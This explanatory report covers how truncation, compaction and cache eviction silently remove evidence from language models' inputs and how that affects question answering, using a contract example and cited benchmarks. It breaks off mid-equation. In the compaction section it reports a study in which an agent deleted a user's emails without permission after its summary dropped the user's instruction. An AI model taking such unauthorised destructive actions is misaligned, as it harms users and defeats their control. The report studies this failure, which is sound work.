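# When a language model's evidence is silently cut from its input: effects on question answering

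## What does it mean for evidence to be silently removed from a model's input?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions about documents such as contracts, medical records and long email threads. According to *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026), a paper on detecting what gets lost, they now rarely read the full original text. Software between the user and the model may cut off an end of the document, drop the middle or replace pages with a summary. It may also delete part of what the model has stored after reading. This does no harm if the discarded part was irrelevant, but sometimes that part is the evidence, meaning the passage from which the answer follows. The removal is silent when no error, notice or marker shows the gap. The model can still produce a fluent, confident answer, and the user has no obvious reason to doubt it.

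### A contract without its page 41

Suppose a company wants to leave a supply contract and asks a model how much notice it has to give. Page 41 of the 60-page contract sets the notice period at 90 days. The company's document system has a length limit, so it passes only the first 15 and last 15 pages to the model.

Systems usually measure length in tokens, the units into which software splits text for a model. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rate of three-quarters of an English word per token. At 500 words a page, the contract is about 40,000 tokens long, and the model receives about 20,000 of them. The retention ratio, the share of the original that the model receives, is 50%.

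A common way to shorten a text is to drop the middle. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, a study of how shortening affects test scores, Arjmandi (2026) writes this as head(x, αL/2) joined to tail(x, αL/2), for a text x of length L and a retained share α. With L = 60 pages and α = 0.5, this keeps 15 pages from each end and cuts page 41. A budget of 40 pages would have kept page 41 as the first of the last 20 pages. The cut falls in the same place whether the user asks about notice, prices or signatures.

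Arjmandi also separates signal, the smallest part of a text sufficient to determine the answer, from distractor, which is everything else. Here the signal is perhaps one sentence. A system could delete the other 59 pages without harm, or delete only that sentence and make the question unanswerable, so the retention ratio alone is a poor indicator of whether the evidence was kept.

The remaining text still looks like a contract. It opens with a title, the parties and a list of definitions. Page 15 ends with a complete sentence in the payment terms, and the next line, from the top of page 46, begins a clause on confidentiality. The governing law clause and the signatures follow. A careful reader might notice that the clause numbers jump from 9 to 31, but real contracts have gaps in their numbering too, and the text contains no notice that anything is missing.

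Much smaller cuts can do the same damage. In *Compression-Aware Abstention*, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026) give the example of a question about who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The answer is Mike Medavoy. After the few tokens that spell his name are deleted, the passage "still reads fluently and still looks on-topic", and their model answered "Kevin Smith".

### What the model has to go on

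A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own reply. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares it to working memory and gives a maximum of 1 million tokens. The contract would fit into that 25 times. Systems cut text anyway, because many models have smaller windows and tokens cost money. Accuracy and recall also fall as the input grows, according to the same page, so a developer can have good reason to send less than would fit.

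As the model reads, it computes vectors (lists of numbers) for each token and stores them in the key-value cache, which it uses to generate later tokens. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a review of memory mechanisms in language models, treats this cache as short-term memory that may not outlast the session. To save space on the hardware, some systems evict (delete) the cache entries of tokens that score as unimportant.

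Everything else comes from training. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users, calls this built-in knowledge parametric memory, because it is stored in the model's parameters. The training data presumably included thousands of contracts, and the model may well have learned from them that 30 days is a common notice period, but this contract was not among them.

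### Six possible outcomes

To classify a reply, we first have to know whether the input contained enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an input as sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. Sufficiency can therefore be judged without an answer key, and an input can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. For the notice question, the 60 pages are sufficient but the 30 pages are not.

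The model can then answer or abstain. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum, with hedged replies ("I can't say, but I suppose...") in the middle. In the table, abstention also includes replies saying that the text does not contain the answer.

| Evidence in the input? | Reply | In the contract example | What it amounts to |
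| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | Right answer | "90 days" | Correct and supported |
| Present | Wrong answer | "60 days" | Evidence overlooked or misread |
| Present | Abstention | "I can't find a notice period" | Needless abstention |
| Absent | Abstention | "The text I received gives no notice period" | The appropriate reply |
| Absent | Wrong answer | "30 days" | Wrong unsupported answer |
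| Absent | Right answer | "90 days" | Right unsupported answer, from memory or luck |

If a contract's notice clause has been cut from a model's input, the abstention "The text I received gives no notice period" is true, but "The contract has no notice period" is false and could lead a company to end the contract without giving notice.

Researchers disagree about how to score the last row. Joren and colleagues rate every reply as correct, abstaining or hallucinated, so a right answer counts as correct with or without evidence. Wen and colleagues set out a five-cell scoring grid in which any reply other than an abstention is incorrect when the model should have abstained. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari likewise give credit only for refusing once the evidence is gone. The same "90 days" can therefore count as a success in one paper and a failure in another, which makes their main figures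 hard to compare.

The table also sorts replies by what the input contained, which is easier to establish than what the model used. A model can answer correctly from memory even when page 41 is in its input. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied a similar problem in answers that cite documents. A cited document can support a statement even though the model never relied on it, and they found that the model had not genuinely relied on the cited document in up to 57% of citations.

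### Is a right answer without evidence a good answer?

A second contract could be identical to the first except that page 41 says 30 days. After the cut, the model receives the same 30 pages from either contract, so it has the same chance of giving any particular answer. If it answers "30 days", it is wrong about the first contract and right about the second. The right answer is no more trustworthy than the wrong one, because it reflects what contracts usually contain and is correct only because the second contract has the usual term.

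The standard vocabulary comes from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). Faithfulness means staying consistent with and truthful to the supplied source, while factuality means being true of the world. An answer can have one without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a document that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the document.

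Silent removal can make a wrong answer harder to detect by deleting the sentence that contradicts it. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish claims that a reference text contradicts from claims that it merely fails to support. The answer "30 days" contradicts the original 60-page contract but is only unsupported by the 30 pages the model received. Software that checks answers for contradictions with the model's input would therefore find nothing wrong.

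Some researchers count every unsupported addition as an error. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *RAGTruth*, a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses with human annotations. They labelled information absent from the source as hallucination even when it might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They did so because models make a fair number of mistakes on detailed facts, partly due to outdated built-in knowledge. They tagged the possibly true cases separately so that others could count them differently.

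Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) are more lenient in *FaithBench*. Their annotators could mark an addition as "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supported it and a reader would accept or welcome it. Joren and colleagues are more lenient still, since their ideal model answers whenever the input and its own knowledge together are enough.

Which view is right seems to depend on the question. If the company asks what country its supplier's home city is in, an answer from memory is fine. But general knowledge can't reveal what notice period two parties chose. Valjakka and colleagues defend factual correctness as the standard for general-knowledge quizzes, but they accept that faithfulness is often the intended target when a task rests on supplied documents.

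Lei and Liu use the term "silent evidence loss" for cases where the evidence for an answer is removed but the model's answer stays the same. They show how this can lead to later errors even when the first answer is correct. In their example, a US travel guide loses the sentence telling visitors to drive on the right. One model still answers "the right" by default, so a check that compares answers before and after shortening finds no problem. A second model then gets the same shortened guide, relies on a different default and answers "the left".

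A model's memory is least reliable where a document departs from common knowledge. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, companies, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones, so that a fact recalled from training would be the wrong answer to any question that depends on those details. All nine models they tested did worse at reasoning over the invented versions, but their wrong answers were rarely the original real-world ones. Models therefore seem to rely on plain recall only rarely while they still have the relevant text to read. In the contract case the model doesn't have that text, so nothing in the input contradicts the default of 30 days.

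Not all correct but unsupported answers come from memory, either. Joren and colleagues examined examples and found yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time, questions with only a few possible answers, and questions where the input supplied one step of the reasoning and the model supplied the rest.

### Overlooked, announced and never retrieved

The model can also overlook page 41 when it is present, as when the system sends all 60 pages and the model still answers "30 days". Long inputs make this more likely, and earlier research cited by Arjmandi found that models retrieve information from the middle of a long text less reliably than from its ends. Arjmandi argues that it doesn't follow, as some people conclude, that the middle is the right part to cut, since text that is hard to use may still contain the answer. Asking again or moving the passage may help the model use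 evidence it overlooked, but if the page was deleted, the system has to supply it again. Telling the two failures apart requires searching the exact text sent to the model, which the user usually cannot see.

A system can also announce what it removes. A line such as "pages 16 to 45 omitted" doesn't restore the evidence, but it gives the model a reason to abstain and the user a reason to check. The notice helps only if the model or the user sees it. On newer Claude models, for instance, a reply that hits the window limit stops with a code that goes to the developer's software, which may or may not pass it on. According to Anthropic, some Claude models also receive a running count of the tokens they have left, but the count doesn't show what an earlier step dropped. Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary, can be partly silent, because the user may know that it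 happened but not which details were lost.

In other cases the evidence never reaches the input. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step picks passages from a collection and places them in the model's input. If the search returns those same 30 pages and misses page 41, the model receives exactly the text it would have received after the silent cut. It has no record of how that text was selected, so its behaviour cannot depend on whether a search missed the page or a length limit removed it. Findings about missing retrieved passages therefore also apply to truncation. Joren and colleagues treat the two alike in practice, cutting retrieved text at 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens and judging sufficiency the same way each time. The exact rates may differ, however, because search results often look like loose fragments while a truncated contract reads as continuous.

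The findings carry over only in part to cache eviction, where the model reads the full text before the system deletes anything. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari tested the same 7-billion-parameter model with tokens deleted from the prompt and with tokens deleted from the cache, keeping 80% of the tokens each time. The model answered about half the questions correctly when the deletions were made in the prompt. When they were made in the cache, it correctly answered only 1 of the 69 questions whose evidence had survived. A wrong answer after eviction is therefore weak evidence that the passage containing the answer was deleted.

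## Where does the evidence get lost before the model answers?

A document passes through several pieces of software between the user's disk and the model, and any of them may shorten it. An upload tool extracts the text and may pass on only part of it. The model provider's interface enforces a length limit. If the model works as an agent, meaning that it runs in a loop and calls tools such as search or a file reader, the software around it may trim what each tool returns. In a long session that software may also replace the earlier conversation with a summary. (Cache eviction comes later still.)

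Most of these steps cut text by position, keeping the beginning, the end, or both, whatever the user asks. Whether the evidence survives therefore depends mainly on where it is in the text. The steps differ more in whether anyone finds out that text was cut than in how they choose what to cut.

### Uploading the file

ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for companies, can leave text out of the model's input when a user uploads a long document. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the product places up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly in the input. If a single document is longer, it includes only the first 110,000 tokens and puts the rest only in a search index. That remaining text reaches the model only if a search finds it, and OpenAI's GPT-series models run just one search per prompt.

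When a user uploads several files, the software first divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then shares out another 55,000 in proportion to what is left of each. Suppose the company with the 60-page supply contract uploads five such contracts, each 40,000 tokens long. Each contract gets 11,000 tokens in each round, which is enough for 33 pages in total. If the software counts from the start of each file, as it does with a single file, page 41 and its notice period are missing from all five. A single contract would have fitted in full. OpenAI publishes the rule and warns that it may change without notice, but the help page doesn't describe any message in the chat when a file exceeds its share.

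Users tend to discover such limits by accident. *Silent Truncation*, a blog post by Bryan (2026), describes asking Mistral's assistant to review a 243,000-character technical document. The upload tool passed on roughly 45,000 characters, or 19%, and the model reviewed the opening argument as if it were the whole text. Bryan noticed only at the sixth document, when the model's review left out a second half that other models had discussed at length. Pasting the full text into the chat worked. This is weak evidence about Mistral's product in general, because it is one person's account and the exact limit comes from the model's own explanation.

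### An error message or a silent cut

Developers usually use a model through an API, an interface that accepts text from their program and returns the model's reply. If the text exceeds the context window, the API can reject the request or cut the text and process what remains. The large providers now mostly reject such requests by default.

OpenAI's main API, the Responses API, has a "truncation" setting with two values. Under "disabled", the default, a request that is too long fails with a 400 error. Under "auto", the server drops items, such as messages, from the beginning of the conversation to make the input fit, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, part of the documentation for its Java library, has an earlier description in which "auto" drops items from the middle.

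That difference matters when a user pastes a contract into the first message and then asks questions about it for an hour. Cutting from the beginning deletes the contract first, while cutting from the middle would probably spare it. A developer who chose "auto" based on the earlier description may be wrong about which text could be cut.

Some developers have also found "auto" cutting text that should have fitted. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user posted a test in which GPT-5.2 received a single message of 136,958 tokens, far below the input limit of 272,000 tokens given by another user. The API counted all 136,958 tokens with truncation disabled, but only 72,002 with "auto".

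Further tests in the thread point to a cap on each message. When the user split a 700,000-character text into two equal messages, nothing was missing. When one message was longer, at 77,951 tokens, the reported total was 5,949 tokens short, which again leaves exactly 72,002 tokens for that message. Nobody from OpenAI confirmed the behaviour in the thread, and it may have changed since. But the test is easy to repeat, and the figures match too closely to be a counting mistake. The only sign of the cut was the input token count that the API reports, so only a developer who had counted the tokens beforehand could notice it.

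OpenAI has a separate Realtime API for live conversations. By default, its server drops the earliest messages once the conversation is too long, according to OpenAI's *Class RealtimeTruncation*. Developers can turn this off and get an error instead.

Anthropic has moved from silent cuts to errors. According to an earlier documentation page, *Understanding the context window*, models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on would return an error "rather than silently truncating the context". At that time, the error appeared whenever the input plus the requested length of the reply exceeded the window. Anthropic now says that the API rejects any input that is too long by itself, on every model, with the message "prompt is too long". If the input fits but the reply might not, models from Claude 4.5 on accept the request. The end of the answer may then be cut off, but the evidence stays in the input.

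The rule covers only the API. Anthropic adds in a footnote that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can manage the context window on a "first in, first out" basis, dropping the oldest text first. The same over-long conversation could therefore produce an error for a developer but be silently cut for someone using the website.

Cohere, a Canadian provider, is the exception to cutting by position. *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?*, published by Cohere, says that the "AUTO" setting in its Chat API splits the supplied documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the rest fits. Page 41 would be much more likely to be kept under this setting, because a question about notice should rank a clause about notice highly. The page could still be dropped if the clause used different words, such as "termination for convenience", and was ranked low as a result. According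 to Cohere, customers who run its models on Azure, on Amazon's cloud or on their own machines can't use "AUTO" and instead get a setting that drops parts of the history and documents and keeps the rest in order. A third setting, "OFF", returns an error when the input is too long.

### Models on a home computer

Silent cuts are easiest to run into with Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Its default context window depends on the graphics card's memory. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default is 4,000 tokens for cards with less than 24 GiB, 32,000 for cards with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. The smallest default applies to most home computers and holds about six of the supply contract's 60 pages, while the middle one holds 48. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, web search and coding tools.

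In the code for version 0.5.13, Ollama handles input that is too long by starting from the latest message and working backwards, adding older messages until one doesn't fit. It drops that message and all earlier ones, but always keeps the latest message and any system messages, which hold the developer's standing instructions. If a user pastes the contract into one message and asks about the notice period in the next, the program can delete the whole contract and keep the question.

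Ollama records the truncation in a "debug" log line, which most people never see because Ollama hides these lines by default. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of an online course on Ollama, describes the same behaviour and points to a proposal to turn the line into a warning.

A prompt that is still too long after the older messages have been removed is cut again. In the forum thread *OLLAMA and max_tokens etc*, a user posted a log from December 2024 with the warning "truncating input prompt", a limit of 2,048 tokens and a prompt of 2,527. This warning does appear at the normal log level, but it goes to the server's log on the user's machine, and the user's news-report program had appeared to be "working somewhat".

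Newer versions of Ollama give developers more control. The current code has a "truncate" option, which Ollama describes as cutting the chat history if the prompt exceeds the limit, but the description doesn't give the default. The public API reference, Ollama's *Generate a chat message*, doesn't list this option or any field in the reply that would report a cut. The closest field is a count of the tokens in the prompt, so developers must again compare two numbers to tell whether anything was cut.

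Cutting the prompt silently is not technically necessary. The server of llama.cpp, another program for running models locally, returns a 400 error when a prompt is too long. The developer who introduced that code, in llama.cpp's *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length*, justified it by saying that all other such programs return an error of this kind. Ollama's code suggests that not all of them do.

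### Tool results cut on the way to the model

An agent's input can lose evidence even when the context window is nearly empty. The harness, which is the software that runs a model's tools and controls what text the model receives, can cause this by cutting off long tool results. Many harnesses cap the length of each result, separately from the window's limit.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured how often tool results were cut in their own agent. The agent reads traces, which are detailed records of what the core of the Linux operating system did, and names the process responsible for a fault the researchers planted. Over 720 runs, its tools returned 11,189 results. The harness cut 3,827 of them, about a third, although the largest prompt in any run was only 23,000 tokens, or 5.75% of the model's 400,000-token window.

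The harness turned each result into JSON, a text format made up of labelled fields, and kept only the first 6,000 characters. JSON written by the same program lists its fields in the same order every time, so the cut always removed the same fields. Two of the fields were adjacent lists of containers (isolated packages in which programs run). The earlier list reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls, while the later one, which was no less important, reached it in only 4.7%, or about 35 calls.

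Evidence of the process that caused a fault appeared in the early list if the process started during the recording, but only in the late list if it was already running. The agent scored between 40 and 55 out of 60 on faults caused by processes that started during the recording, and between 0 and 24 when the process was already running. Sehgal and colleagues had previously attributed this gap to the limits of what such traces can reveal.

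They then checked that the cutting rule alone damaged the data. Their records contained both the full tool results and the text that the harness had sent, so they could run 864 real results through two rules without a model. The original rule turned every result over the limit into broken JSON, while a repaired rule that cuts only between records broke none. The original rule damaged just 2.5% of the calls in this sample, so a developer who spot-checked a few at random would probably have seen nothing wrong. But it damaged half of the process listings, which an agent needs when it is looking for a culprit.

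The worst case came from a real deployment with 21 containers, one of which had too little processor time. The listing was 33,370 characters long, more than five times the limit. The original cut kept 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, which contained the evidence.

Sehgal and colleagues found that their agent lost evidence at later stages as well as through cutting at the front of the pipeline. The agent splits an investigation among several workers, subtasks that each have a limited number of steps. In a set of 554 workers, 51% stopped at exactly that limit, so some evidence was never gathered. Another 98 workers passed nothing on to the stage that writes the verdict. That stage could not distinguish a worker that found nothing from one that never reported what it found. For question answering, unreported findings are more worrying than ungathered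 evidence, because the system had the evidence and then answered without it.

### Did the cut cause the wrong answers?

The match between missing lists and wrong answers suggests that the cut caused the errors, but the two kinds of fault may also differ in difficulty. The researchers also added two new analysis tools when they repaired the cut, so a later improvement could have come from either change. They therefore ran a controlled experiment and wrote down their predictions in advance. They kept the model, tools and task fixed and put one defect at a time back into the repaired harness, for a total of 145 runs.

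The table shows results for faults whose culprit started during the recording. All figures except the scores are medians per run. "Yield" is the number of findings the agent recorded divided by the number of computations it ran.

| Harness | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Yield | Input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 | 567,000 |
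| Original cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 | +5% |
| Original cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 | +14% |
| No cut, fields in reverse order | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 | −12% |

With the original cut, the agent lost 40% of its tool results but still named the right process every time. However, it made 28% more tool calls, or 43% more when the fields were in reverse order, and ran roughly twice as many computations. It recorded 11 findings in each case, so the lower yield reflects the extra work.

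Sehgal and colleagues expected accuracy to drop in the third row, where reversing the fields moved the culprit's list from the part that survives to the part that the harness deletes. The culprit did disappear from every listing, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs. It was the busiest process in the recording, with 14% of all events, so it appeared in the top rows of every sorted table the agent made, and those rows survive a cut.

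From this the researchers inferred that a cut causes errors only if the agent has no other way to reach the answer, and that extra work appears before errors do. This rule seems plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. It also suggests that the contract question is close to the worst case, because a notice period may appear in only one sentence on one page, while a busy process leaves traces in many tables. A model that receives a single shortened text and has no tools can't look for page 41.

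The type of damage may also matter. Broken JSON ends in the middle of a record, which gives the model at least a hint that something is missing. The hint is much weaker when page 15 of a contract runs smoothly into page 46. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how an agent would respond to a cut that left the text looking whole.

To test whether the cut affected accuracy, the researchers went back to the recording from the real deployment, where the service at fault was inconspicuous and appeared only in the late list. Three earlier attempts had left nothing to compare because even the repaired agent couldn't solve the task. After the researchers gave the workers more steps, the repaired agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs. The agent with the original cut named it in none of its 5 runs, each of which contained 10 to 14 broken results.

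This result is in the expected direction, but it comes from only 11 runs on one recording. If the cut made no difference, all three correct answers would still fall in the repaired group about one time in eight. The three repaired runs that failed did so for reasons unrelated to missing data, which shows how noisy the task is. Sehgal and colleagues consider it established that the cut destroys evidence and makes the agent work harder, but they leave open whether it caused the accuracy gap in the original 720 runs. They tested only one harness, one model and one kind of task.

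The researchers' first scorer also nearly misled them. It gave credit whenever the agent mentioned the culprit, even in passing, which raised one version's score from 2 of 15 to 14 of 15. They noticed during a check after 46 runs and switched to counting only the name in the agent's final answer. Anyone comparing accuracy figures for shortened inputs should probably check whether each paper counted any mention of the correct answer or only the final answer.

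### How common is this kind of cut?

The researchers also read the code of seven packages that developers use to build agents. Two contain general-purpose code that cuts text by position. One function in langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, which loses evidence at the end. The smolagents package deletes the middle of any output longer than 20,000 characters, along with any evidence there. The same tool result could therefore support an answer in one package and not in the other.

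Three more packages don't cut tool output at all. That avoids this loss, but long results then fill the context window sooner, and a later step has to deal with them. Only one of the cuts that Sehgal and colleagues found follows the structure of the text. It removes whole lines of output from a command-line tool and adds a notice that it has done so, but it isn't the default.

Developers have little chance to notice the problem. An ordinary log records only the text that reached the model, so it omits whatever the harness removed earlier. The usual warning signs are also absent. The context window looks almost empty, and the extra tool calls barely change the running time, because waiting for the model took up a median of 84% of that time in the recordings examined.

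### Compaction

Long conversations can also lose evidence when they approach the limit of the context window, because many systems then compact them into a summary, usually written by a model. Anthropic recommends this as the main strategy for long conversations and offers it as an automatic service. Unlike a cut by position, a summary can keep what seems important from anywhere in the text. But the model has to choose what to keep before the user asks the next question.

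*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often side constraints survive compaction. These are standing instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". They aren't evidence in a document, so the figures don't carry over directly to questions about contracts. But like the notice period, each constraint is a short statement that appears once in a very long text and matters only later.

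Their first experiment shows how losing an instruction can lead to an error. An agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, under the instruction not to act until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. The researchers then prompted it to continue, without giving permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 that lost the instruction, so the loss usually did no visible harm.

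In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 instructions into histories of ordinary chats, sessions with tool use and long research tasks. Most of the histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or roughly 80% of a 128,000-token window. After compaction, another model judged whether the substance of the instruction was still there. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the instructions.

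The methods differed widely in how many instructions they preserved. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none, because the instruction was in the first turn. LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens it rates as dispensable, also preserved almost none. Summaries written by language models did better, and those by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept up to 98% of the instructions in one setting but as few as 6.7% in another. In the sessions with tool use, retention reached about 90% with histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew.

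To test whether the losses affected behaviour, the researchers asked the model that continued the session to choose between two actions, only one of which obeyed the instruction. After compaction, it chose correctly in about 54% of cases, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers added the instruction back after the summary, it chose correctly in 94% to 98% of cases, so the earlier errors evidently occurred because the instruction was missing, not because the model was unable to follow it.

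Inserted instructions are somewhat artificial, since nothing else in the history refers to them. Wang and colleagues therefore also examined records of agents working on real software bug reports and requests, which contained 126 constraints written by people. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. Some survived only because the agent had repeated them while it worked. Evidence from a document might also survive this way if the agent quotes the sentence before compaction.

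In most settings, models summarizing a history kept an instruction more often when it was near the end. The researchers think this is because late text is closest to the request for the summary, which comes right after the history. In support, they found that halving the history to 50,000 tokens made models keep instructions from the start and middle more often, but not those from the end. Earlier research on retrieving facts found instead that models did worst with facts in the middle. For summaries, a contract that a user uploads at the start of a session and then discusses for hours is in the least favourable place.

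Calling an instruction important helped a little, raising its retention from 9.1% to 22.0% with one combination of model and summarising prompt, and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another. Marking a sentence in a contract this way requires knowing in advance that it will matter.

Whether evidence survives also depends on what the system exempts from the summary. OpenAI says its compaction service returns all of the user's messages, followed by a single item that stands for the rest. An instruction the user typed or a contract pasted into a message should therefore survive word for word. If the agent opened the contract with a file-reading tool, the text isn't part of a user message, and its notice period survives only if the compacted item preserves it.

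## How much accuracy is lost when the input is cut, and how is that measured?

Comparing a model's accuracy on the same questions with full and shortened documents measures the net effect of the cut. The cut removes distractors, which can make the evidence easier to use, but it may also remove the evidence itself. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, for example, the lost evidence could have lowered it by 25 points, while having less irrelevant text to read raised it by 5.

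Researchers can measure the effect of cut input unintentionally, because many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) contain texts that are too long for some models. *LongBench* (2023), a collection of long-document tasks, drops the middle of such texts because the two ends may hold the instructions or the question. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models remember an agent's work history, cuts long histories in the same way. The models it compares have context windows ranging from 32,768 tokens to more than a million, so those with small windows lose more of the history, and a low score for one of them may partly reflect that loss.

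### What a model gains from a shorter text

Irrelevant text can greatly lower a model's score. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks from 11 benchmarks with and without distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when they added an unrelated document, and to 48.0 when they added text that resembled the question but didn't help to answer it.

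Length alone can also lower accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, stretched 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens each with irrelevant text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could still recite 970 of the problems word for word, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only spaces. But the effect varied a lot between models, and GPT-4o lost only 1 point on such problems with 30,000 spaces added.

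Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tried to separate the effect of input length from that of distracting passages. They built inputs of 131,000 tokens from a passage with the answer, "hard" distractors on the same topic and random Wikipedia passages. They then shortened the inputs in two series, gradually removing hard distractors in one and random passages in the other. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both, so the gain came from the shorter length. Removing hard distractors raised accuracy more than removing random passages only towards the end of the series, at 27,000 tokens, when almost no hard distractors were left.

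Their explanation is that a model divides its attention among all the text it reads. If a share *p* of the distractors is hard, the evidence gets roughly this share of the attention:

1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*)

Here *a* is the total pull of the distractors if all of them are easy, and *b* is their total pull if all of them are hard. In Llama 3.1 8B, *b* was about 340 times *a* when the easy distractors were a repeated filler sentence. So if 10% of the distractors are hard, they contribute 0.1 × 340 = 34 units of pull and the easy ones contribute 0.9, which means the hard ones account for 97% of the total. In the supply contract, clauses that set other notice periods, such as the one for price changes, would be hard distractors. A cut that removes half the pages would probably leave some of them.

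### Is the middle the right part to drop?

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that models use the middle of a long input less reliably than its ends, but newer models differ widely in how much position affects them. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by putting the one document that held the answer at five positions among 20 documents. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 points between its best and worst positions, and that of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, by only 6.8. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found far larger differences when a maths problem was hidden among worked solutions to other problems, in inputs of 64,000 tokens. Moving the problem from the end to the middle lowered MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy from 96% to 8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's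 did not fall.

The middle of a document seems about as useful as the ends to a model like GPT-5.2, so cutting the middle to save tokens is as risky as cutting any other part. MiMo-v2-Flash and similar models, however, may not use evidence in the middle even if the system keeps it.

In *∞Bench* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of more than 100,000 tokens, the model Kimi-Chat did much worse on one task when the answer was in the middle of the input. Truncation had removed the answer before the text reached the model, although the result looked like another case of a model overlooking the middle.

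### The same samples, cut in two ways

Arjmandi avoids the problem by making two shortened versions of every sample. One drops the middle, whatever it contains, and the other drops only distractors, so the evidence stays. Both nominally keep 75%, 50% or 25% of the text.

The second cut is possible only if software can identify the evidence in advance, so the study uses four artificial benchmarks:

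- BABILong, by Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), scatters short facts such as "Mary moved to the hallway" among sentences from old books and asks where a person or object is. The evidence-keeping cut preserves every fact and thins out the book text. There are 240 samples, 20 for each combination of three question types and four lengths.
- GraphWalks gives a long list of links between points and asks which points a search from a given start will find. The cut keeps every link that the search could follow. There are 50 samples.
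- MRCR v2 is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. The cut keeps those requests and their replies. There are 50 samples.
- Oolong asks which label is most or least common in a list. Every item counts, so there are no distractors to remove, and the benchmark serves as a control. There are 110 samples.

The study covers three Claude models, listed here from smallest to largest: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the first two benchmarks.

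Arjmandi compares each shortened sample with the full version of the same sample, so differences in difficulty between samples cancel out. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test then ranks the changes by size to determine whether gains or losses dominate. On BABILong, each answer is either right or wrong, so the test amounts to comparing how many answers flipped in each direction. With so many comparisons, some would appear significant by chance, so Arjmandi uses Holm's correction to set a stricter threshold.

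The table shows the BABILong results at 25% retention. Scores are shares of correct answers.

| Model | Full input | Middle removed | Change | Change when all facts are kept | Difference between the two cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.058 | −0.138 | +0.083 | 0.221 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.333 | 0.158 | −0.175 | +0.104 | 0.279 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.717 | 0.283 | −0.433 | +0.008 | 0.441 |
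| GPT-5.5 | 0.921 | 0.308 | −0.613 | +0.017 | 0.630 |

Opus 4.7 lost a net 104 correct answers when the middle of the text was removed, but gained 2 when the cut spared the facts. The contrast is clearest for single-fact questions in texts of 32,000 tokens, where Opus got 19 of 20 right with the full text, 6 with the middle removed, and 19 when the cut spared the facts.

A stronger model does little to prevent this kind of loss. GPT-5.5 led Opus by 20 points on full inputs but by only 2.5 points when the middle was cut.

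### Subtracting one effect from the other

The last column of the table comes from a simple piece of accounting:

change after middle removal = effect of less irrelevant text + effect of lost evidence

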